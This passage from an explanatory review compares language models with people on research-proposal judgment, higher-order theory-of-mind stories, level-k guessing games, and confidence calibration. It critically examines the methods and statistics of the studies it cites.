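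Mizumoto and colleagues call their counts conservative because the counts missed right answers that the model worded differently. But the counts could also be too high. The researchers searched for exact matches, and a short common word can appear in pages of reasoning without the model ever proposing it as the answer. A model that lists dozens of candidates will also sometimes include the right one by luck, and its failure to recognize that answer is then weak evidence of poor judgment.

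The study describes this kind of failure as relatively rare in people, but its participants weren't asked to think aloud. We know how often they gave the right answer, but not how often they thought of it and moved on. People and models can therefore be compared on how often they solve the riddles, but not on how often they discard a right answer.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Unlike the judgments discussed so far, this one has no answer key.

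Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each prompt's proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

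The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these preferences 60% of the time, and the other models ranged down to 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree 77% of the time. They took a score for each proposal from another researcher, who hadn't discussed it with the first, and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. In the only 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

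Fable 5's 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues also tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60%. But there is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

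A rerun on newer models shows little sign of progress. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) found that two scored near chance and a third scored below it.

The original results suggest one way a model could score below chance, which is strange for a model that is merely bad at a task. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. On those pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the prompt better, although they had seen the researchers' instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, so some of the disagreement came from using the wrong standard. The models were also inconsistent,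 since swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

We can't tell from this how models compare with the average person. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and most people would struggle to follow the proposals. The test also focused on cases that researchers found clear. Before the discussions and filtering, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. A reader of the *TASTE* post doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score each batch of 15 proposals on their own and an hour to discuss them in pairs, or about ten minutes per proposal.

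It is easier to train and test models on finding arithmetic errors than on choosing research proposals, because the right answer is easier to check. Two competent markers will agree that 4 + 3 is the wrong sum for three children's tickets, and a calculator can settle any dispute. Developers can therefore reward a model for millions of correct verdicts of this kind. When researchers disagree about a proposal, sometimes one of them has misread it, but sometimes they disagree about whether a technique would work, and nobody finds out until someone has done the research.

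Models do better where experiments can supply the answer. *TasteVal* (2026) tests the ability to design experiments and scores the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat its expert baseline, which was the best attempt at each task by specialists who had first spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split within political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

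A different but equally good taste in research is unlikely to fully explain why the models' judgments differ from ours. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which measures how well models anticipate the research that a community goes on to do, cautions that agreement with the community isn't the same as merit. But in a blind comparison of AI proposals that the community hadn't pursued and human papers that were similarly out of step, experts judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. TASTE has the reverse problem, because a model could score well by working out what these ten researchers like without being good at judging research.

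## Reasoning about what other people are thinking

Guessing which proposals ten particular researchers will prefer, without judging the research, is an exercise in theory of mind. Psychologists grade such exercises by how many mental states they nest inside one another. Suppose some friends are planning a party:

- First order: Maya thinks the party is on Friday.
- Second order: Leo knows that Maya thinks the party is on Friday.
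- Third order: Ana hopes that Leo knows that Maya thinks the party is on Friday.
- Fourth order: Tom suspects that Ana hopes that Leo knows that Maya thinks the party is on Friday.

### GPT-4 against 29,000 adults

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) used seven short stories about social situations, which the team wrote and didn't publish so that models couldn't learn them. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters thought or felt, two at each order of theory of mind from the second to the sixth. The team collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom read one story and judged one statement. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are out of date.

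| Order, as Street and colleagues count | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

The paper's abstract highlights GPT-4's lead over adults at the sixth order. GPT-4 gave 52 right answers out of 56 and adults gave 46, but the 56 come from just 14 statements, each tested under four conditions. This lead isn't statistically significant, whereas the adults' lead at the fifth order is.

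The human scores are also majority votes. About 50 people judged each statement under each condition, and Street and colleagues counted people as right about a statement if more than half of them were. As with the judges in the earlier example, a majority can be right far more often than its typical member. So GPT-4 roughly matched the majority vote, and it probably did better than the average adult in the group.

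### When four layers collapse into one

A question about nested beliefs doesn't always require nested reasoning. Suppose Tom, Ana, Leo and Maya are at dinner together when the host announces that a party will be on Friday. The answer to "What day does Tom think Ana thinks Leo thinks Maya thinks the party is?" is Friday, which follows from the announcement alone. But if the host later tells Leo privately that the party has moved to Saturday, Leo will think it is on Saturday and that Maya still thinks it is on Friday. His own belief then comes from the private conversation, and his belief about what Maya thinks comes from the announcement.

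You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, turn this into a measure. For a question with *k* layers, they find the latest event that settles what the first person thinks (*s*₁), then the one that settles what the first person thinks the second thinks (*s*₂), and so on. The effective order is the number of different events:

*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*.

Street and colleagues count the test-taker's own mind as the first order and add an order for every mental-state verb, even when two are side by side. If we count parties instead, their sixth order is only third or fourth. The average effective order of their statements rose from 1.0 at the lowest level to 2.0 at the highest, and no statement exceeded three. For 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story stated the nested thought outright. These figures are approximate because a language model did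 the annotation, but the test was clearly much shallower than its labels.

You et al. then wrote stories in which every layer depends on a different event. They tested four current models without extended thinking and 20 people from a Chinese survey panel.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
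| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 14% |
| People | 58% | 32% | 58% | 7% | 12% |

With extended thinking, the four models averaged about 61% at the fourth order and 58% at the fifth, far higher than people's scores. But the people answered questions about only three stories and couldn't reread them, while the models had access to the text as they answered. Street and colleagues found that leaving the story on the screen made no significant difference to people's scores, though the statements in that study required much less tracking of who knew what. People relied on shortcuts too. They got 42% of fourth-order questions right when a shallower line of reasoning gave the correct answer, and 7% when it didn't.

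When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers instead of asking open questions, Claude Opus 5.5's score across all the questions about the prose stories rose from 34% to 92%, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55% to 58%. Being able to eliminate options seems unlikely to explain a jump of 58 points, so Claude's low scores in the table may reflect how it answers open questions more than what it can work out.

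Many of the models' wrong answers were correct answers to a shallower question, such as what Tom thinks Ana thinks when the question went on to Leo and Maya. This was true of 75% of the wrong fourth-order answers from the open model Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B. Blocking these two models from using particular paragraphs showed that their correct answers depended heavily on the paragraph with the deciding event, while their shallow answers depended on the paragraph that settles the shallower question. So the models were using the story, but they often stopped partway along the chain of beliefs. The four larger models, still with extended thinking, did better when they only had to record who had seen or heard what and a simple program followed the chain. Their averages rose to 83% and 86% at the two deepest orders.

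### Popcorn in a transparent bag

Much simpler stories had already raised doubts about whether models reason about beliefs. In one standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she will believe it contains chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories, like making the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn. According to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she would believe it contained chocolate. Ullman concluded that the model probably had no theory of mind.

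Pi and colleagues looked for the step that models were missing. They took 14 stories with transparent containers, added one hint at a time, and ran each version 20 times. With two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the story tells the reader | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
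| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The review *Understanding Large Language Models* takes this as evidence that models have trouble with the physical world, since a model that learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag. That is part of the explanation, because telling GPT-4 that she looked at the container helped. But explaining what "transparent" means didn't help at all, and the most effective hint was about her mind, not the bag. A sceptic could reply that Pi and colleagues fixed the reasoning by supplying the inference about her mind that the test was meant to measure.

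In a later paper, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. Some mean giving the same answers as people, and others mean computing those answers the way people do. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen, where she left it, just because forks are usually in kitchens, without considering what she believes.

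Failures can mislead too, because an altered story is often more complicated and a model may fail because of the physics or the extra detail. In one experiment, people also did worse on altered stories, although not as badly as the models. And once someone publishes a story that a model gets wrong, its developer can train on that story, which Hu and colleagues call "training away", so a later success on the same story shows very little.

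Hu and colleagues prefer tests of how models compute their answers. But comparing models' answers with people's would be enough to find out whether models do better than the average person, provided that both are tested on the same stories and the stories are new and varied.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, met the first of these conditions. They wrote 14 new stories using seven of Ullman's kinds of change. Claude with reasoning turned on got full marks on all ten stories of five kinds, and GPT-5 lost marks on only two of those ten. Without reasoning, Claude earned 7 of the 10 available points.

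On the other two kinds, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on one. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer is presumably the suitcase, because a flower lying on top of it would be in plain view. Claude seems to have recognised the type of story and missed the change, just as models do with altered riddles. But no people took this test, and some might well have given the same answer as Claude.

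Direct comparisons with people give mixed results, depending on the model. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan and act to give others particular beliefs. Its statistics imply success rates on the false-belief tasks of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference between people and Sonnet 4.5 wasn't significant. In the chimpanzee study described earlier, people beat every model. *CoMMET* (2026) reports that models are nearly perfect on simple tasks but much weaker at explaining why a character is surprised or confused, and that even Gemini 3.1 Pro makes errors in these explanations.

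### Guessing what others will guess

Games test reasoning about other minds through what players do. In the best-known one, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Level-k reasoning counts the steps of "what will the others do, given what they expect" that a player takes. A level-0 player picks at random, which averages 50. A level-1 player expects that and picks two thirds of 50, a level-2 player expects level-1 opponents, and so on:

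50 × (2/3)ᵏ = 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, …

The numbers approach 0, which is the equilibrium because nobody can do better by switching if everyone picks 0. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that people mostly stop after one or two steps of reasoning.

In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, first guesses averaged 36.7, as Teo (2026) notes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. The target for such a group is two thirds of that, or about 24.5. A level 2 guess misses it by 2.2, level 1 by 8.9, level 3 by 9.7 and the equilibrium by 24.5. Someone who works out the full solution and picks 0 does about as badly as someone who picks 49. A good player has to judge how far other people will reason and then go one step further.

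Many people find even an easier version difficult. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played two such games for money, and only six chose 0 in both. In a three-player game, where 0 is no longer a safe choice, the students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who picked 0 against the chatbots often explained that they expected the chatbots to reason well or to cooperate. But both chatbots, early versions now long out of date, picked 50, so anyone who picked a lower number beat them.

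Newer models tend to err in the other direction, reasoning too far for their opponents. Teo cites an experiment in which leading models guessed around 18 and people around 37. If the target was two thirds of the people's average, the models would still have beaten a typical person, missing the target by about 7 rather than about 12. Zhang and Sarkar cite a study of different guessing games in which reasoning models took about three steps of reasoning and people fewer than two.

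Deeper reasoning doesn't guarantee wins, however. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks from behavioural science, the best models won 17% of their guessing-game sessions. An average player in a group of six would win about as often, so how poor that result is depends on the size of the group. But three leading models each got 95.6% on the same benchmark's economics contest questions, so knowing economics evidently isn't enough to make a model win the guessing game consistently.

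### Working out the level or recalling it

The guessing game and its solution appear in many textbooks and articles. A model that picks 22 may have reasoned about its opponents, or it may have learned from its training text that 22 is a good guess.

Teo argues that models recall a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then stick to it. He tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Guesses mostly fell as the models got larger, but the largest picked 44.44 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning on the usual scale, but it is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps starting from 100. The 3-billion-parameter version guessed about 0.9, 44.5 or 39.2 depending on how precisely its parameters were stored, and these differences can hardly reflect a view of its opponents.

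Most of Teo's evidence comes from a second game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token put in a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor with less. People start generously and then cut their contributions by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, in line with theory, but it almost never cut its contribution in a known final round.

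This is consistent with recall, but also with a trained habit of cooperating. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions started out more generous than models without that training. He also notes that larger models in another benchmark do stop contributing in the last round, so his conclusion may apply only to small, older models.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, redesigned the games so that recall wouldn't help and each action would reveal exactly one level. In many games, the same action can fit more than one level. Suppose two players divide ten coins and get nothing if they ask for more than ten in total. If a level-0 player asks for 7, a level-1 player asks for 3 and a level-2 player asks for 7 again, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2.

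In one redesigned game, each player asks for 50 to 70 points and receives them. Asking for exactly two fewer than the opponent earns 24 extra points, and asking for exactly one fewer earns 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The well-known original game rewards undercutting by one, so a model that applied its solution against a level-0 opponent would ask for 69 and get 77 points, instead of the 92 it would get for asking for 68. In another game, with five players in a ring, the right actions are, in order, 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so always subtracting the same number fails.

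Four models from 2026 played against opponents at ten levels of reasoning depth. The researchers either told the models the opponent's level or had them infer it from 30 past moves. An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly one level above the opponent's.

| Game | Told the level: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro | Told the level: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shown past moves: all four models |
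|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 points | 89–91% | 49% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 88–93% | 54% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 84–88% | 49% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five-player ring | 71–87% | 41% | 55–66% |

When told how many levels ahead the opponent reasons, three of the models were usually right in games they couldn't have memorised, so they must have been computing their answers. Sonnet was nearly always within one level, because it worked out each step correctly but usually took one too few. These models followed chains of up to ten levels, while earlier experiments found that people reach about four at most. But telling a player how far the opponent reasons removes the part of the guessing game that people find hard. No people played these versions, and they might also manage ten steps with pen and paper.

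The marking may partly explain the very low scores with past moves. In the game of dividing 20 points, both players get what they ask for if the total is 20 or less. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets 80% of their request and the other gets nothing. The researchers simulated the past moves with some randomness, so a level-1 opponent asks for 19 less than half the time and usually asks for less otherwise. The answer marked correct is 18, which is the best reply to 19, but asking for 15 would earn nearly twice as much on average against the moves that the model sees. A model that allowed for the randomness would therefore get no credit. The models did well in the game of asking for 50 to 70 points, where the simulated opponents rarely departed from the move expected at their level.

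Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tested whether models reason about other players or just continue a trend. Fifty copies of GPT-5 each decided, over six rounds, whether to join a project that paid

private value + *β* × (number who join) − price.

A larger *β* makes the others' choices matter more. In equilibrium, the decision depends on the current price and not on earlier rounds, so changing the order of the six prices should make no difference.

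With *β* at 0.75 and steadily rising prices, seeing the last three rounds cut the typical gap between the number who joined and the equilibrium from 11.1 players to 5.6. In one of the orders where prices jumped up and down, the gap fell only from 18.7 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was mostly extrapolating and that the benefit of seeing past rounds mostly disappears without a trend. Their figures don't fully support the second claim, because with *β* at 0.25, seeing past rounds cut the gap from 17.2 to 3.3 in another order without a steady trend.

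Also, ignoring the past is the right strategy only if everyone else is playing the equilibrium, and the other copies of GPT-5 weren't. A player who sees fewer others join than theory predicts should take that into account, for the same reason that a good player in Nagel's experiment wouldn't have picked 0. The effect of reordering the prices does suggest that GPT-5 relies on trends, but using history isn't in itself a failure to reason about the other players.

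## Confidence in one's own answers, compared with people

The last of the four bat-and-ball tasks was self-rating, in which people say how likely their own answer is to be right. Researchers usually find that both people and language models are overconfident. Which does better depends partly on what a study measures, because a test-taker can be very good at one part of self-rating and very bad at another.

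### Three measures of confidence

Suppose Ruth and Carl each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Ruth says she is 80% sure of every answer. Carl says he is 99% sure of each answer he gets right and 90% sure of each one he gets wrong.

To measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

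calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where bin *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *N* answers. Ruth's error is zero, because she is right exactly as often as she says. Carl's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 90 = 18.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 20 wrong answers he was 90% sure of. Working bin by bin stops overconfidence on some answers from cancelling out underconfidence on others, but only if the bins are narrow enough. A single bin for everything from 90% to 99% would bring Carl's error down to 17.2 points.

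Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Carl scores a perfect 1. Ruth scores 0.5, the same as someone who picks confidence levels at random. AUROC ignores the overall level of confidence, so Carl's overconfidence doesn't lower his score.

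Carl's ratings are more useful than Ruth's to anyone who has noticed that his answer is wrong when he says "90%", but they would badly mislead a stranger who took them at face value. Some measures barely distinguish the two. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.160 for Ruth and 0.162 for Carl.

AUROC has a flaw of its own, which is that people who know more tend to score higher even if they are no better at monitoring themselves. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend a correction that psychologists use for questions with two possible answers. It starts from how well the test-taker can tell two kinds of case apart, such as sentences with and without a missing word:

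*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is how often a respondent says a word is missing when it is, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say so when it isn't. The function *z* turns each rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, and *d′* is the hit rate's position minus the false-alarm rate's. Someone who is right 80% of the time in both cases has a false-alarm rate of 20%, so their *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that a respondent with ideal self-monitoring would need to produce the same confidence ratings. A meta-*d′*/*d′* ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of that information was lost.

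The correction can be large. Under the standard model behind these formulas, an ideal self-monitor has an AUROC of about 0.58 when right 60% of the time and about 0.76 when right 80% of the time, though the ratio is 1 in both cases. A ratio above 1 is possible only with information that arrived after the answer. If Carl had taken a two-choice test, he could have corrected any answer he knew was wrong by switching to the other choice.

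### Football, Oscars, drawings and trivia

The most thorough comparison with people is by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. They ran five studies between late 2023 and early 2025, recruiting Americans on Prolific and using chatbots that were free at the time:

- Football: 502 people predicted the results of professional games over ten weeks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did so once a week.
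- Oscars: 106 people picked the winners in nine categories. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did so 15 times each.
- Drawings: 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so 30 times each.
- Trivia: 110 people said whether the answers to 22 questions were above or below a given number. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 100 times each.
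- University trivia: another 110 people answered 30 two-choice questions about an unnamed university, using data that wasn't online. The same four chatbots took part, with newer versions of Gemini and Sonnet.

People and models rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. Cash and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between that estimate and the actual number. The table gives the average gap as a percentage of the number of questions.

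| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard/Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 16 | 9 | 11 | – | – |
| Oscars | 18 | 14 | 9 | – | – |
| Drawings | 12 | 18 | 67 | – | – |
| Trivia | 17 | 16 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| University trivia | 14 | 22 | 12 | 5 | 12 |

Some of these gaps are too small to count as differences. Including estimates made before the task, the models were better calibrated than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, worse in seven and level in four. Sonnet was better calibrated in every comparison. Gemini was very poorly calibrated on the drawings, recognising an average of 0.93 sketches out of 20 but estimating that it had recognised 14.4.

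The second table gives the average AUROC per person or run, based on the ratings of individual answers.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard/Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Drawings | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| University trivia | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

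On the university questions, Sonnet was a real-life Ruth. It knew almost exactly how many it had got right but had hardly any idea which ones. Gemini was more like Carl on the drawings, hugely overconfident but as good as people at giving its right answers higher ratings. (That figure is shaky, because 11 of its 30 runs had no right answers and the rest had very few.)

Steyvers and Peters point out that these AUROCs don't control for accuracy. This matters most for the trivia, where Sonnet was right 73% of the time and people only 52%, barely better than guessing. Ideal self-monitors with those accuracies would have AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.52, so Sonnet's lead may only show that it knew more. Greater knowledge can't explain why Gemini also had a higher AUROC than people, because it was right just 45% of the time. On the university questions, correcting for accuracy would favor people,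 who had a higher AUROC than Sonnet despite being less accurate.

One hundred runs of a model also provide less evidence than answers from 100 people because, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge, a model tends to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A model's lead on the trivia could be due to a few of the 22 questions.

### Correcting the estimate afterwards

In the last three studies, people and models also estimated their scores before the main round, after a short practice with feedback. Comparing these estimates with the ones they gave afterwards shows whether they learned anything about their performance from doing the task. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, that only people seemed able to adjust. One of the researchers gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards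 estimate 16.

The real adjustments were smaller. On the drawings, people expected to get 13.1 right, got 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. The average error in their estimates fell from 2.95 drawings to 2.36. ChatGPT expected to get 13.2 right, got 12.5, and then raised its estimate to 16.1. Its average error rose from 1.47 to 3.67.

On the trivia, people's estimates didn't improve. They got 11.5 right but lowered their estimate from 11.2 to 9.7, which is fewer than they could expect to get right by tossing a coin. On the university questions, their average error fell from 4.84 to 4.28, a change just short of statistical significance. Haiku's estimates improved in both of those studies, and Sonnet's improved in one. Across all three studies, people's estimates clearly improved in only one but never became significantly worse, whereas Gemini's became significantly worse in all three and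 ChatGPT's in two.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as struggling to remember something, and that models have no such experience. That would explain the results for ChatGPT and Gemini better than those for Haiku.

### Two smaller comparisons

*Generative AI as a metacognitive agent* (Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues, 2024) reports that models outperformed people on every measure of metacognition. The claim rests on a comparison of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with two people who had recently passed a professional exam for coaches. The models and the people picked the best and worst responses to 20 situations a coach might face and rated their confidence. An expert set the answer key.

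The people and the models all got every "best" response right, so there were no mistakes that low confidence could have flagged, and the near-perfect sensitivity scores in the paper mean little. On the "worst" responses, the people were right 30% of the time and the models 40%, and neither group's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so these questions may have tested agreement with one expert more than skill.

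The models' main advantage was in overconfidence, which averaged 21 percentage points for them and 74 for the people. But the people were right 30% of the time, so overconfidence of 74 points would put their average confidence at an impossible 104%. At least one of their figures must be wrong. The models' average understates their error because three were overconfident and two were underconfident, which partly cancelled out. Ignoring the direction of the error, the models were off by an average of 39 points. GPT-4 had also helped write the questions. Even without these problems, two coaches couldn't represent the average person.

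*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested 69 people and eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One task asked for numerical facts, such as how many subway stations New York has, and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.21 for people and ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for the models.

These figures aren't quite comparable, because Oliveira used an ordinary correlation for people and a rank correlation for models. The models' published scores on this task come from ordinary correlations. Converting those scores back to correlations gives a range of 0.44 to 0.76, which would put all eight models ahead of people. GLM-5, for example, has a rank correlation of 0.12 but an ordinary correlation of 0.56.

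Each model answered only 24 of these questions, so even the best rank correlation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.55, has an error range of 0.14 to 0.80. The human figure comes from 125 answers, fewer than two per person. The participants were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and academic and professional contacts. Of these, 97% had a degree and 88% used AI every day. Oliveira sensibly doesn't claim to have found a gap between people and models.

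### Why the studies disagree

Besides sample size and accuracy, the way researchers ask for confidence can change the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the eight models on Oliveira's numerical questions and the worst on another task, with 12 factual questions and a confidence scale from 0 to 100. On that task, its confidence was 100% for eleven answers and 95% for the other, although the scoring program marked only eight right. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which the design of the scale affected the quality of confidence ratings even for GPT-5.2. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for confidence first, and then for the answer in a separate prompt, significantly reduced overconfidence.

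Marking errors can also make a model look overconfident. One of Flash's four "wrong" answers named the right Nobel laureates but included a middle initial that the scoring program didn't expect. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), an automatic marker marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 26% of another's, because it didn't recognize right answers inside longer sentences. Models that give longer answers would therefore seem more overconfident.

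Confidence also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. But they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people. So even when people and models answer the same questions, their overconfidence can differ because one group finds the questions easier. On Cash and colleagues' trivia, Sonnet was the most accurate test-taker and the only underconfident model.

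Pooling everyone's ratings can put people at a disadvantage, because two people who are equally confident may give different ratings, such as 70% and 90%. Repeated runs of one model probably use the scale more consistently. On the drawings, the AUROCs from pooled ratings were 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT, too close to separate. Averaging individual AUROCs instead gave 0.83 for people and 0.77 for ChatGPT, a significant difference.

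### What a model says and what it computes

All these comparisons use stated confidence. Researchers can also measure a model's internal probabilities, for example the probability it assigns to each of the options A, B, C and D before it answers. They can't do this with people, so a direct comparison has to use what both say. But the internal probabilities can show whether a model whose stated confidence is inaccurate has better information than it reports.

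Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently find that a language model's internal probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests that part of the problem may be that models fail to communicate their uncertainty.

Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found that the stated confidence of GPT-4o and two Llama models was calibrated about as well as their internal probabilities, or slightly better. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one is about separating right answers from wrong ones, not calibration. The models in this study had also written out their reasoning first. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will assign a very high probability to C next, even if it assigned C a lower probability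 earlier.

Post-training can distort the internal probabilities too. In GPT-4 it made them less well calibrated, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

### What newer models have changed

Reasoning models seem to be better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and to say how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. They calculated the true probabilities from American life tables. Five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for six chat models. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the true probability much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

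This is progress, but a model can do well on this task by calculating how spread out ages at death are, which is reasoning about the world rather than about itself. The models may also have seen the life tables in training. Good calibration here doesn't guarantee that a model knows when it has misremembered a fact.

Servajean and Servajean tested sensitivity in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium by asking the models to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task, enough to avoid small-sample problems. The ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence reflected much of the available information, but not all. GPT-5's ratio was similar across the three tasks, while its AUROC rose and fell with *d′*.

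In one case, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging sentiment than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. The ratios measure how far the models fall short of the ideal, and they can't be used to compare the models with people because no people took these tests.

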